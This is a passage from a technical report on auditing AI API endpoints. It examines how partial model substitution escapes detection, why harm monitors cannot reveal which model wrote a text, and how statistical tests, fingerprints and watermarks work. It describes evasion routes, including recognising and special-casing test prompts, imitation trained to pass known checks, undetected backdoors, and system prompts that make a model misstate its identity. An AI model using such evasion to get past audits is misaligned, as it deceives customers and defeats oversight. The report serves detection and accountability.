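distance between honest and actual service = ρ · TV

With TV = 0.6 and ρ = 0.1, the distance is 0.06 and her best guess is right 53% of the time. Even if the two models never gave the same answer, she would reach only 55%, because nine answers in ten would still be genuine. *API-TAIL* (2026), a paper from TokenRhythm Technologies on auditing endpoints by their text, calls partial substitution "invisible in any single response". This is slightly overstated, since a single response gives a little evidence, but 53% is close to the 50% she would get by chance.

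A customer may care less about the endpoint than about the one answer she acted on. Suppose she somehow knows that ρ is 0.1, and her answer opens with a heading. Out of 100 answers, the substitute writes 10, of which 8 have headings, and the claimed model writes 90, of which 18 have headings. The heading therefore raises the chance that the substitute wrote her answer from 10% to 8 in 26, or about 31%, but the claimed model is still more likely to have written it.

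The share can be far smaller than a tenth. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* considers changes a company makes while the model is running, which could affect a single demographic group, political party or person. If a provider did this to one user in 10,000 and TV were 0.6, the best guess of an auditor with an ordinary account would be right 50.003% of the time. For a targeted user, ρ is 1, but she sees only her own answers, so she has nothing to compare them with.

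### What is left after scoring

If a monitor computes a harm score from a text, the score carries no more information about which model produced the text than the text itself does. This follows from the data-processing inequality, a result in information theory. Any rule for guessing the model from the score can also be used to guess it from the text, because the guesser can run the monitor on the text first and then apply the rule. So no rule based on the score can beat the best rule based on the text.

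A harm monitor's score could be as useful as the text for identifying the model only if it preserved everything in the text that distinguishes the two models. But a well-trained monitor discards the differences of style that an auditor would want to use. For example, a soup recipe should get the same low score in Claude's style as in Qwen's.

Suppose a monitor flags 0.2% of the claimed model's responses and 0.3% of the substitute's on the same traffic. The distance between the two models' distributions over "flagged" and "not flagged" is then only 0.001, even if the distance between their text distributions is 0.6.

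| What the auditor sees of one response | Best guess if the provider swaps every request | Best guess if it swaps a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| The text | 80% right | 53% right |
| Whether the monitor flagged it | 50.05% right | 50.005% right |

Counting flags over many responses helps, but slowly. Suppose the auditor knows that the claimed model's rate is p₀ = 0.002 and wants to detect a rise to p₁ = 0.003. She accepts a 5% chance of accusing an honest endpoint and wants a 90% chance of catching a dishonest one. (Statisticians call this a one-sided 5% test with 90% power.) The usual approximation for the number of responses is

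n = [1.645 · √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 1.282 · √(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₁ − p₀)²

where 1.645 and 1.282 are the standard values for 5% and 90%. This gives about 20,600. She would expect about 41 flags from an honest endpoint and 62 from a dishonest one, and would raise the alarm at 52. If the provider swapped only a tenth of requests, the flag rate would rise from 0.2% to 0.21%, and she would need about 1.75 million responses.

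Even a clear rise in the flag rate would not show that the model had changed. Suppose the monitor flags 5.1% of answers to security questions and 0.1% of everything else. If security questions make up 2% of the traffic, the overall rate is 0.2%. If a few security firms sign up and that share grows to 4%, the overall rate rises to 0.3% even though the model is the same. A change in the monitor can also shift the rate, as when Anthropic retrained its biology classifier.

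The auditor could rule out a change in users by sending the same prompts every time. But once she has answers to the same prompts, she would do much better to compare those answers than to count how many the monitor flagged.

When a provider sends flagged requests to a fallback model, a flag is evidence of which model answered. For example, if Anthropic's rules send flagged biology questions from Fable 5 to Opus 5, someone who learns that a question was flagged can infer that Opus 5 answered it. But this inference holds only if the provider followed its own rules, which the customer can't check from the flag.

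### Cases that test the argument

Many substitutes are harmless, and a harm monitor should not flag a correct, harmless answer because the wrong model wrote it. Besides the swaps described earlier, Song's list of realistic cheats includes dropping the earlier turns of a conversation and reducing the reasoning effort. All of these can make answers worse without making them dangerous. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) adds that a reply from a cheaper model, or one that an attacker had tampered with, could still read like a competent one.

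When Anthropic announced FlashProve, a research prototype for proving which model computed an answer, it warned that judging by the output alone is unreliable even when the output is good, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Develops Tools to Confirm AI Models’ Identities* (2026). Anthropic was presenting its own solution and so had a reason to stress the problem, but the point doesn't depend on trusting Anthropic, because many models can answer an ordinary question well.

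Genuine models from careful companies also produce harmful answers, which is why companies monitor them. In the shadow-API study, the official Gemini 2.5 Flash scored as more harmful than the resold endpoints under one attack, so an investigator who took harm as a sign of substitution would have wrongly suspected the official model.

Sometimes the text includes a claim about which model wrote it. In August 2026, a model called Ox Alpha appeared on OpenRouter with no maker named. *Auditing Anonymous AI Models* (Xi, 2026) reports that users tried about 300 times to get it to identify itself and never got a credible answer. Six days after it appeared, an official announcement revealed that it was GLM-5.3-Flash, from the Chinese company Zhipu. Xi also notes that models from the same family, run on people's own machines, have misidentified themselves as Claude.

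Neither result is surprising, because what a model writes about itself depends on its training text and its system prompt, and a reseller can add to the system prompt. One line of instructions may be enough to make Qwen introduce itself as Claude. "I am Claude" is therefore weakest as evidence when someone is trying to pass off another model as Claude, which is the case that matters most. A wrong name is slightly more informative, since a careful cheat would have avoided it, but a model can also give the wrong name when nobody is cheating, as the GLM models did.

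The provider's own logs are the hardest case for the argument because they do record which model answered. If an engineer loads the wrong version by accident, the logs are probably the best way to find out. But they are still the provider's claim. Song objects that even a signed receipt is a statement by the party whose cheating the customer wants to detect. The signature shows who made the statement and that nobody has altered it since, but not that it is true. Sending a copy of the logs to an outside party every day prevents the provider from rewriting an entry later, but the entry may have been false from the start.

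A log can also be accurate but incomplete. Suppose Anthropic's records show that Claude answered a request from a reseller's account. If you trust Anthropic, you can conclude that Claude sent the reseller an answer, but not that the reseller passed it on unchanged or that the customer's answer came from that request.

### But models have recognisable styles

People who use these models every day often say they can tell them apart, and they may well be right. The argument above limits what a single text can prove, but evidence from many texts adds up. In the example with the headings, an auditor who collects nine answers and judges by whether most have headings is right about 98% of the time. If the provider swaps only a tenth of requests, headings appear in 26% of answers instead of 20%, and she needs more than 800 answers to be as accurate, which is a lot but still possible.

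API-TAIL reports a real version of such a test. It uses the claimed model's weights to compute how unlikely each answer would be if that model had written it, then counts the very unlikely answers. In test mixtures where a substitute wrote 10% of the answers, the test had at least a 69% chance of catching the substitution with 200 answers in 13 of 16 settings. Song's claim that such cheating is undetectable from the visible text at low rates is therefore too strong, at least for an auditor who has the claimed model's weights and can collect a few hundred answers.

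How often the test caught a substitute depended heavily on the substitute. With the providers' default settings, it caught an older Qwen release 69% of the time when one company hosted it, but never when Qwen's developer hosted it, even after the number of answers was doubled to 400. An auditor who gets a clean result can't easily tell whether the endpoint runs the claimed model or a substitute that her test misses.

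Honest providers also change the text. They choose temperatures, penalties for repeating words, and default system prompts, usually without documenting them. According to *AgentProv*, system prompts that a provider adds can change the text so much that text-based tests wrongly indicate substitution. So the auditor has to decide in advance which variations count as honest, and the reliability of her verdict depends on that decision.

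Her candidates must also include the right model. A test that can return only "Claude" or "Qwen" will misattribute text from GLM to one of them. Xi's procedure avoids this by allowing "cannot attribute" as a result, which seems sensible. A substitute may also have learned the claimed model's style through distillation, and TV shrinks as the imitation gets closer.

A monitor that scores answers for harm still does not show which model wrote them. Comparing many answers with those of known models is a separate test, even when both use the same stored text. That test measures the endpoint as a whole, so a customer who lost money because of one answer learns only how often the endpoint substitutes another model, and has to estimate from that how likely it is that her answer came from a substitute.

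### A verified model can still do harm

Even with perfect evidence that Claude Opus 5 wrote the email about the new bank account, the customer wouldn't know whether the account belongs to her supplier or to a thief. Ticong makes the general point about FlashProve that accuracy, safety and suitability for the task still need separate evaluations after a successful identity check.

Identity does matter for safety, but less directly. Help Net Security notes that outside evaluators currently can't confirm that the model they tested is the one being served. If they could, their findings would apply to the service. Suppose an evaluator confirmed the match and found that a certain attack succeeded in 2 of 1,000 attempts. The provider could then expect roughly the same rate from similar attacks on its customers' endpoint, provided the system prompt and safeguards were the same. In 10,000 such attempts,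 about 20 would succeed, and all 20 answers would pass the identity check. Finding those answers would still require a monitor or a human reader.

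## Testing an endpoint by its answers

One answer is weak evidence about which model wrote it, but an auditor can collect as many answers as she can pay for. She can then compare them with a reference, which is a set of answers she knows came from the claimed model. For an open model, she can produce the reference by running the published weights herself. For a closed model such as Claude, she has to buy the reference answers from the developer's own endpoint.

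### How short answers add up

Suppose an auditor asks an endpoint to name a number between 1 and 100, twenty times in separate conversations. (The figures are invented.) The claimed model says "42" 40% of the time, and a cheaper rival says it 10% of the time. She gets "42" eight times. Each "42" is four times as probable from the claimed model as from the rival, and each other answer is only two-thirds as probable, so she multiplies:

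(0.4/0.1)⁸ · (0.6/0.9)¹² = 65,536 · 0.0077 ≈ 505

The answers are about 505 times as likely to come from the claimed model as from the rival. If she believed beforehand that one endpoint in ten used the rival, her odds on the claimed model rise from 9:1 to about 4,500:1.

But the 505-to-1 ratio compares only those two candidates. The same answers favor the claimed model by only 1.1 to 1 over a third model that outputs "42" 35% of the time. More answers and better questions help distinguish the models.

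### Model Equality Testing

In practice the auditor doesn't know these percentages, and she may have no particular rival in mind. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2025) avoids both problems by testing only whether the endpoint's answers and the reference answers come from the same probability distribution.

The auditor first chooses prompts and collects the same number of answers from each side. In their main experiments, Gao and colleagues asked the model to continue 25 snippets of Wikipedia text in five languages. They collected ten continuations of each snippet, each up to 50 tokens long, for a total of 250 answers from each side.

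She then needs a kernel, which is a function that measures how similar two answers are. Theirs gives 0 to answers to different prompts. For two answers to the same prompt, it counts the positions at which they have the same token:

k(y, y′) = Σ 1[yᵢ = y′ᵢ]

where 1[…] is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. This is crude, since one extra word at the start shifts everything after it and ruins the match. It still caught more differences from few samples than the alternatives they tried, such as counting only identical answers.

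The kernel gives a distance between the two distributions, called the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD:

MMD = E[k(y, y′)] + E[k(u, u′)] − 2 · E[k(y, u)]

In this formula, y and y′ are two separate reference answers, u and u′ are two separate answers from the endpoint, and E is the average over all such pairs. If both sides run the same model in the same way, the three averages are equal and the MMD is zero. If the two sides differ, answers from one side usually resemble each other more than they resemble answers from the other side.

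Suppose a prompt asks for a coin flip, and the reference returns "heads" 70% of the time and the endpoint 50%. Two reference answers match with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. Two endpoint answers match with probability 0.5, and so do one answer from the reference and one from the endpoint. The MMD is 0.58 + 0.5 − 2 · 0.5 = 0.08.

Random samples give a distance slightly different from zero even when the endpoint is honest, so the auditor uses a permutation test to estimate how large a distance chance alone would produce. She pools all the answers, randomly relabels half of them "reference" and half "endpoint", computes the distance again, and repeats this a thousand times. If the endpoint is honest, the labels make no difference and the real distance should look like the shuffled ones. If only 12 of the 1,000 shuffles give a distance at least as large as the real one, she can reject, at the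 usual 5% level, the claim that both sets of answers come from the same distribution. At that level, she will wrongly reject about one honest endpoint in twenty.

A test's power is the chance that it catches a real difference. Gao and colleagues compared answers token by token and found a median power of 77.4% against quantized and watermarked copies. (A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that a provider adds to the text.) Many endpoints return plain text instead of tokens, and comparing character by character is harder.

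| What runs in place of Llama 3.1 8B | Chance of catching it |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, or OLMo 7B | 100% |
| Llama 3 8B, the previous version | 76% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, the larger model | 75% |
| A 4-bit copy | 100% |
| A watermarked copy | 32% |
| An 8-bit copy | 7% |

The test flagged the 8-bit copy 7% of the time, barely above its 5% false-alarm rate, so it can hardly detect that copy at this sample size. It detects further training much better. More than half the time, it flagged a Llama 3 8B that had been fine-tuned with a single pass through 1,000 examples, even when the examples were code and the test used Wikipedia text.

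### The audit of Llama endpoints

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial endpoints run by nine companies. Each endpoint was advertised as serving one of four Llama models from Meta. An endpoint passed if its answers matched those produced by Meta's weights at either of two standard precisions. Eleven failed, including all of Perplexity's. Each test cost a dollar or less.

This does not show that eleven endpoints ran the wrong model, because a quantized copy, a watermark, a hidden system prompt or an ignored temperature setting would also change the answers. Perplexity's Llama 3 8B gave answers that differed from those of Meta's weights about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo's do. But the samples that Gao and colleagues print suggest that Perplexity's answers were simply less varied, which a lower temperature would cause even with the same weights.

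Passing proves little about precision. Together AI openly said that it quantized its models, and its endpoints passed every test. (Liang co-founded Together AI. The paper discloses this and says that the company did not see the work before publication.)

A detectable difference also may not matter to the customer. On a set of programming problems, larger distances tended to go with larger differences in accuracy, but distance accounted for only about 39% of the variation in those differences.

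### Fingerprints from one-word answers

Language models are bad at choosing randomly, and each has its own biases. In *One Token Is Enough*, Bruckner (2026) prompted 165 models in four languages for a random number, letter, animal or city, a favourite colour, a coin flip and so on. Qwen3-Max returned 42 all thirty times it was prompted for a number between 1 and 100, while Claude Sonnet 5 mostly returned 47 and Llama 3.3 favoured 53. Collecting all the answers, about 326,000 in total, cost less than $35.

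Bruckner compares two models by a distance that runs from 0 (the same answers equally often) to 1 (no answers in common), averaged over the 40 combinations of task and language. An auditor accepts an endpoint's claim about which model it serves if its distance from the reference model is below some limit. A stricter limit accepts fewer false claims but rejects more true ones. At the limit where the two error rates are equal, each is 7.3%. With only eight of the 40 combinations, or about 120 one-word answers, the equal error rate is 10.6%.

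Testing an endpoint by its answers is cheap and accurate enough to decide which endpoints to examine more closely, but not accurate enough to accuse anyone. If 50 of 1,000 endpoints were fakes, the full test would catch about 46 of them but also wrongly reject about 69 honest ones.

The company hosting a model also affects its answers. The typical distance was 0.14 between two halves of one model's answers, 0.23 between the same model's answers from two hosts, and 0.46 between the answers of two different models. In ten of 34 pairs of hosts serving the same model, the distance was larger than between the most similar 5% of pairs of different models. Bruckner describes those ten as further apart than two distinct models typically are, which overstates the result because that typical distance is 0.46. One pair, two hosts of Llama 3.2 3B, did exceed it, at 0.72.

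Parikh (2026), in *Forty Questions*, used more questions and fewer repetitions: 96 requests such as "Name a smell. Reply with one word only.", with eight answers each from 94 models. Most models give the same few answers to most questions. The useful answers are the odd ones, because a model that says "petrichor" when the others say "lavender" tends to say it again. To identify an unknown endpoint, Parikh computes a score for every model m:

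score(m) = Σ log[(n + 0.1) / (N + 0.1 · V)]

The sum runs over the endpoint's answers. N is the number of times model m answered that question when its profile was made, n is how many of those times it gave this answer, and V is the number of different answers given across all the models, plus one. The test picks the model with the highest score. This is the multiplication from the "42" example, done with logarithms. With N = 8 and V = 20, an answer the model always gave counts as 81% probable and one it never gave as 1%. Without the added 0.1, a single answer missing from a model's profile would rule that model out.

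The test identified the right model 54.5% of the time from 10 answers, 92.5% from 40, and 98.4% from answers to all 96 questions, compared with 1.1% for guessing. Even the generic system prompt "You are a helpful assistant." lowered accuracy by six to nine percentage points, and a prompt that gave the model a name and a friendly manner lowered it by up to 16.

Parikh then questioned endpoints of open models on OpenRouter, for a total of $7.20. Of the 96 he could score, 92 most closely matched the model they were listed as. The four mismatches turned out very differently from one another.

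An endpoint sold as Llama 4 Maverick answered like Google's Gemma 4 31B. Maverick ranked 91st of the 94 models as a match. When asked which model it was, the endpoint named Gemma 4 in two of three replies. Models also split text into tokens differently, and for three test messages the endpoint charged for 20, 43 and 24 tokens, exactly as genuine Gemma endpoints did, while genuine Maverick endpoints charged for 15, 40 and 21. None of these three clues is conclusive alone, but it is hard to think of an innocent explanation for all of them. The provider replied that it was serving Meta's official 8-bit release and did not address the token counts. The endpoint later disappeared from OpenRouter.

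An endpoint sold as Kimi K2.5 looked like the older Kimi K2. Genuine K2.5 endpoints did too when Parikh switched off their reasoning, so the mismatch probably came from settings. An endpoint for DeepSeek V4 Flash resembled different models on different days, and Parikh could not say what it was running. The last endpoint, Mistral's own for Mistral Small 3.2, sometimes looked like a newer Mistral release. Token counts could not distinguish the two releases because they share a tokenizer. *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage* (2026) warns more generally that token counts do not establish a model's lineage.

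Parikh's 4 in 96 and the Llama audit's 11 in 31 measure different things. Parikh looked for the known model nearest to each endpoint, and a slightly altered copy will usually be nearest to its original. Eighteen of his 92 matching endpoints still differed detectably from other hosts of the same model.

### Hidden prompts and false accusations

Zhu and colleagues proposed another approach in 2025, the rank-based uniformity test. The auditor sends each prompt to the endpoint only once and generates perhaps 100 answers to it from the reference weights. She scores all 101 answers by how high their tokens rank among the reference model's candidates, and notes where the endpoint's answer falls among them. If the endpoint runs the reference model, every position is equally likely. Over 200 prompts, about 20 of the endpoint's answers should fall in the most unusual tenth, and if 60 do, something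 has changed. The prompts can be ordinary questions, so the test looks much like normal use.

Like Model Equality Testing, this test reacts to anything that changes the wording of the answers. *AgentProv* measured how often that leads to a false accusation by adding only a system prompt to five small open models and keeping their weights fixed. The prompt was a single space, "You are a helpful assistant.", or about 50 tokens of customer-service instructions.

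| Test | Single space | Short prompt | Long prompt | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model Equality Testing | 3 of 5 rejected | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 67% |
| Rank-based uniformity test | 1 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 53% |
| *AgentProv* | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 7% |

Whether these are errors depends on what the auditor means by "the same model". If the term includes the system prompt, the first two tests correctly detected a change. But most people who read that an endpoint "failed" would assume that the provider had swapped the weights, which did not happen in this experiment.

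AgentProv does better because it ignores wording and compares which tools models choose. The auditor describes a task and offers several tools that would do it equally well, such as three calendar services with different names. She does this 50 times in each of 20 situations, shuffling the order of the tools, and compares how often each side picks each one. The distance is again an MMD, with a kernel that is 1 when two choices agree and 0 otherwise. The test distinguished all 630 pairs of 36 open models, and an audit takes 1,000 requests and costs less than a dollar. The comparison of false alarms is less certain because it covers five models and was done by AgentProv's developers.

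Of nine real endpoints on OpenRouter, Model Equality Testing rejected eight, the rank-based test seven and AgentProv two. Nobody outside the providers knows which results were right. The billed token counts suggested a hidden system prompt on five of the nine endpoints, which would explain some of the disagreement.

### When the provider swaps only some requests

Most of these tests fail when a provider substitutes another model for only some requests. Differences in probability shrink in proportion to ρ, the share of requests swapped. The MMD is a squared distance, so it shrinks in proportion to ρ². At ρ = 0.1, the MMD is 1% of its value under full substitution, while the random noise stays about the same.

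AgentProv's test stopped detecting GPT-4o-mini in place of GPT-4o once half the requests went to the genuine model. It also failed to detect GPT-5.4-mini in place of GPT-5.4 when 40% of requests went to the genuine model. A provider that can swap half its traffic undetected would still save a lot of money, although the paper interprets these results to mean that cheating has limited benefit.

*API-TAIL*, whose detection rates came up in the previous section, was designed for this case. It scores each answer separately:

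z = Σ (sₜ − Hₜ) / √(Σ σₜ²)

For the token at position t, sₜ is its surprisal, the negative of its log-probability under the claimed model. Hₜ is the claimed model's average surprisal at that position, and σₜ² is the variance. z measures how much more surprising an answer is than the claimed model's own answers would be. The auditor first finds the temperature at which the whole batch looks most normal, because an honest provider may have chosen a different temperature from hers. She then counts the answers with z above 3. The count grows in proportion to ρ rather than ρ², so this works better at low rates.

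In theory, an honest endpoint would produce such an answer about once in 740, but real ones produce more because of the other settings that providers choose. TokenRhythm therefore ran the claimed model under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations and set the limit at five to eight strange answers in 200, high enough to cover them all. Some of these configurations penalized repeated words. If they had been left out, the test would have flagged the Qwen developer's own endpoint 27% of the time. The false-alarm rate with the full set was at most 6.9% on 26 endpoints that TokenRhythm had reason to treat as honest.

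Under the same calibration, TokenRhythm's adapted versions of Model Equality Testing and the rank-based test detected none of the endpoints that swapped the model for 10% of requests. This result deserves some suspicion because a company was testing its rivals' methods, but it seems roughly right given the ρ² argument.

### What log-probabilities add

An endpoint that returns log-probabilities reveals much more per answer than one that returns only text. Suppose it returns the token "river" with a log-probability of −0.7. An auditor with the claimed model's weights can compute that model's log-probability for the same token in the same position. A result of −0.71 would be unremarkable, but −2.3 would mean that the claimed model gives the token a probability of about one in ten, while the endpoint reported about one in two. Each answer allows hundreds of such comparisons. However, the provider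 supplies the reported numbers and could falsify them.

In *What Can Passive API Access Verify About Model Provenance?*, Kim and Lee asked whether an auditor who can't choose the prompts and sees only one log-probability per token could tell that a model descends from a known one, for instance through fine-tuning. Across 182 variants in six families, their measure reached an AUROC of 0.85 to 1.00. This is the chance that a randomly chosen descendant scores higher than a randomly chosen non-descendant from the same family, so random guessing would give 0.5.

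The same measure could not identify which descendant was running, and it failed when the system prompt was designed to mislead it. Without log-probabilities, the signal disappeared. Kim and Lee conclude that such evidence is good for screening but not for attribution, and they compare it to triage.

When an endpoint returns only text, an auditor can estimate the next-token probabilities by sending the same opening many times and counting how often each token comes next. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) describes this method. In a test on a small open model with up to 16 repetitions, the estimates ranked continuations in much the same order as the true probabilities. But 16 repetitions can't distinguish a probability of 1% from one of 0.1%, since both tokens will usually appear zero times, and the auditor pays for 16 requests to estimate the probabilities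 at a single position.

### Naming the author of a text found in the wild

An investigator who finds a phishing email can't send prompts to whatever wrote it, so she can only examine its style. Style carries a lot of information about which model wrote a text. Bruckner reports that Sun and colleagues trained classifiers that correctly identified which of five models had written a chat response 97% of the time.

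The 97% accuracy applies only when one of the five models wrote the text, a condition known as the closed-set assumption. Suppose an investigator collects 1,000 texts, and 300 of them come from people or other models. The classifier would name the right model for about 679 of the remaining 700. It would also attribute each of the other 300 to one of its five models, so only about 68% of its verdicts would be correct. Higher accuracy on the five models would not reduce those 300 errors.

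As with Xi's procedure, it helps if a classifier can leave an output unattributed. In *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026) trained a separate yes-or-no classifier for each of 24 models, then tested the classifiers on five models that were not in the training data. None of the 24 classifiers identified any of the five as a match. But those answers came from fixed questions in a fixed format, which makes them much easier to classify than an email of unknown origin that someone may have edited.

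Similar answers also don't prove that one model was built from another. Bruckner and Parikh independently found that Palmyra X5, which the company Writer sells as its own model, answers almost exactly like the open model Qwen3 235B. The match is suggestive, but Parikh cautions that it doesn't prove one came from the other. Building a product on open weights may also be legitimate. Comparing answers can also miss a real derivation. Bruckner measured a model that Nvidia had documented as a Llama derivative, and its answers were closer to Qwen's than to any Llama model's.

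### Audits of gateways and unofficial resellers

Lin and colleagues built their classifiers for VeriFlow, a tool for auditing commercial gateways. VeriFlow sends the model 55 questions about competition mathematics, graduate-level science, recent events and geography, with instructions to list its reasoning steps. The classifiers use features such as whether the answer is right and the number and length of the steps. The table gives the share of answers that VeriFlow attributed to the claimed model at five of the ten gateways. Lin and colleagues disguised the gateways' names, and the letters here are arbitrary.

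| Source | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official endpoint | 98% | 97% | 96% | 97% |
| Gateway A | 95% | 95% | not offered | 97% |
| Gateway B | 93% | 97% | 89% | 87% |
| Gateway C | 86% | 35% | 90% | not offered |
| Gateway D | 62% | 48% | 55% | 71% |
| Gateway E | 47% | 13% | not offered | 63% |

Gateway C's 35% doesn't mean that 35% of requests reached GPT-5. A lower reasoning setting or an added system prompt could change the number and length of the steps, as Parikh's Kimi case suggests. Still, gateway C looks nearly normal for two models and very different for the third, newer one. Swapping that model would explain this better than a gateway-wide fault.

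VeriFlow also held 25-turn conversations. The model was told early on that the user's favourite toy was LEGO, told later that it was now Transformers, and asked about it at the end. The official GPT-4o endpoint answered correctly in all five runs and gateway D in two, perhaps because the gateway had cut the conversation history to save tokens. Eight of the ten gateways charged for GPT-4o exactly what their published prices implied, and one charged 63% more than it should have.

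The study's response times are harder to accept. For the mathematics questions, the longest delay was 45.5 to 45.8 times the shortest at all ten gateways and at the official endpoint. Independent measurements should not agree that closely, and the paper doesn't mention the agreement. Until someone explains it, the paper's finding that unstable delays point to model switching is weakly supported.

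Unofficial resellers, or shadow APIs, seem to fail identity tests more often than established marketplaces. AgentProv reports that Zhang and colleagues tested the identity of 24 shadow API endpoints and found that 45.8% failed. One sold as GPT-5 appeared to be GLM-4-9B, a small open model. AgentProv also compared nine OpenAI models sold through OpenRouter with OpenAI's own endpoints, and all nine matched. The two studies used different tests, so their failure rates are only roughly comparable.

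### Where the tests fail

According to Parikh's summary, Cai and colleagues concluded in 2025 that checks relying on software alone are unreliable, and they recommended trusted hardware. Later methods have answered some of their objections better than others.

Matching answers exactly is an unreliable test because the same model can give different answers to the same prompt. Parikh cites an experiment in which Qwen3 235B gave 80 different completions to one prompt in 1,000 tries, even at temperature zero. Tests that compare distributions of answers allow for this variation, so nondeterminism is much less of a problem for them. However, answers also vary between hosts, which can make an endpoint seem to differ slightly from the model it claims to serve even when the claim is true.

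These tests are still weak at detecting quantization. The Llama figures show that an 8-bit copy can easily pass, and API-TAIL isn't designed to catch one, because its legitimate configurations include several quantized versions. A customer paying for full precision would need a more sensitive test, many more answers, or log-probabilities.

Cai and colleagues found that some providers return no log-probabilities, but this matters less now because one-word answers work on any endpoint that returns text. Finding a reliable reference is about as hard as before. An auditor can check a reseller of Claude against Anthropic's own endpoint, but she has nothing to check Anthropic's endpoint against. She can compare this month's answers with last month's, as Gao and colleagues suggest, but a difference would show only that something had changed. Her reference can also be contaminated, even if it comes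 from an official endpoint. If her prompts include security questions, some of the "Fable 5" answers she collects may come from the fallback model. Parikh estimated that about 17% of his profile of Mistral Small 3.2 came from the endpoint that later failed his test.

Providers may also treat test questions differently from other users' questions, which is easier when the test questions are public. AgentProv trained a small Qwen model to imitate a larger one's tool choices in 48 situations. The imitation passed the test in those situations but failed in 12 new ones, so auditors should keep some questions private and replace them often. Parikh also recommends a secret reserve of questions but hasn't tested whether it would work.

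*Trust from afar* studied such evasion on GPT-2, a small and old model. How quickly an auditor noticed a change depended more on the choice of prompts than on what had changed. One responder switched models to get past prompts made of repeated tokens, but a single mixed set of prompts exposed it. A model with a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour set off only by a particular trigger, went undetected with every ordinary kind of prompt. Prompts that took the trigger into account exposed it in one query, but a real auditor may not know the trigger.

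If a provider recognises every test, the auditor receives only genuine answers and cannot learn from them what other customers get. *Trust from afar* acknowledges that no statistical test alone can rule this out. It proposes adding a cryptographic proof that ties each response to a model the provider has committed to in advance.

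## Watermarks, signatures and content labels

The tests in the previous section have to work with whatever text an endpoint returns. A provider can make its outputs easier to trace by adding a mark when it generates them. Different kinds of marks tie an output to different things, but rarely to the full set of weights that produced it.

| Mark | What it ties together | Who can normally produce it |
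|---|---|---|
| Text watermark | The wording and a secret key | Anyone with the key and a language model |
| Signed response record | The text, a stated model name and a signing key | Whoever holds the signing key |
| Content Credentials | A file and a signed statement about its history | Whoever signs the statement |
| Ellipse signature | A list of log-probabilities and a model's last layer | Anyone with that layer's weights |
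| Summary watermark | The wording of a reasoning summary and one registered model | Someone running that model with an auditor's add-on |

### How a text watermark works

Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, proposed a scheme that hides a pattern in the choice of words, and much later work builds on it. In the version with a secret key, the server does the following for each new token:

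1. It combines the key with the previous token and computes a number that looks random but is always the same for the same inputs.
2. It uses that number to shuffle the vocabulary and split it into a "green" list, which holds a share γ of all tokens, and a "red" list.
3. It adds a constant δ to the score of every green token.
4. It turns the scores into probabilities and draws a token as usual.

With δ = 2, a green token's odds against a red one rise by a factor of e², or about 7.4. If two tokens are equally likely and only one is green, the green token's probability rises from 50% to 88%. But if the model gives "Obama" a 99% probability after "Barack", and "Obama" is red while every alternative is green, its probability only falls to about 93%. The pattern therefore builds up mostly where several tokens are plausible, which limits the damage to the text.

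A detector needs the key and the tokenizer, but not the model. It rebuilds the green list at each position and counts how many of the T tokens are green. Someone who writes without the key should land on green tokens about γT times. If the count is g, the score is

z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

The denominator is the standard deviation of the count, so z measures how many standard deviations the text lies above what chance would produce. With 130 green tokens out of 200 and γ = 0.5,

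z = (130 − 100) / √(200 · 0.5 · 0.5) = 30 / 7.07 ≈ 4.2

Kirchenbauer and colleagues mostly use a threshold of 4, which unmarked text should exceed about 3 times in 100,000. At that rate, a platform that checked 10 million human-written texts would flag about 300 of them.

The real false positive rate can be higher because the formula approximates the count by a normal distribution. For 130 green tokens out of 200, the approximation gives odds of about 1 in 90,000, while an exact calculation gives about 1 in 75,000. *A Resilient and Accessible Distribution-Preserving Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023) reports that false positives in practice exceeded the rate the formula predicts, and *Three Bricks to Consolidate Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023) offers tests that do not rely on the approximation. Repetition can also cause false positives. If "Obama" happens to be green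 after "Barack", a human-written biography that repeats the name fifty times gets fifty green tokens from one random assignment. A detector can avoid this by counting each pair of tokens only once.

A small open model, watermarked with δ = 2 and γ = 0.5, averaged about 160 green tokens in 200-token continuations of news articles, and the detector identified 98.4% of these texts. With δ = 1, it identified 77%.

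### What a detected watermark shows

A detected watermark is good evidence that someone generated the text with a particular key. The procedure doesn't depend on the model's weights, so a company can use one key for all its models that share a tokenizer. If Anthropic marked its text with a shared key, an answer from Fable 5 and one from the fallback model would carry the same mark.

A company could also give each model its own key. The detector would have to try every key, so false alarms would rise roughly in proportion, from 3 in 100,000 with one key to about 36 in 100,000 with twelve. Separate keys would help a reseller's customers, because a reseller without Claude's key can't easily add Claude's mark to text from Qwen. But the company holds all the keys, so it could still run its cheap model with the expensive model's key.

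Outsiders can sometimes work out part of the pattern without the key. When each green list depends only on the previous token, an attacker can collect a lot of marked text and count which tokens follow which. Basing the list on more of the preceding tokens makes this much harder, but it makes the watermark more fragile. If the list depends on the previous five tokens, changing one token changes the lists for the next five positions. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest using two or three preceding tokens.

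### Short texts, edits and paraphrase

The score, z, grows with the square root of the text's length. If 65% of the tokens are green, z is about 1.9 for 40 tokens, 4.2 for 200 and 9.5 for 1,000. A short email may therefore go undetected even if every word came from a watermarked model.

Some long texts go undetected as well. In a line of code such as the start of a loop, the first few characters almost determine the rest, so there are few alternatives for the watermark to favor. The same happens when a model recites text from its training data. One watermarked continuation of a news article reproduced the original wording and had a detection score of −1.1. Coding assistants produce a lot of predictable text, so watermarks are less useful for them.

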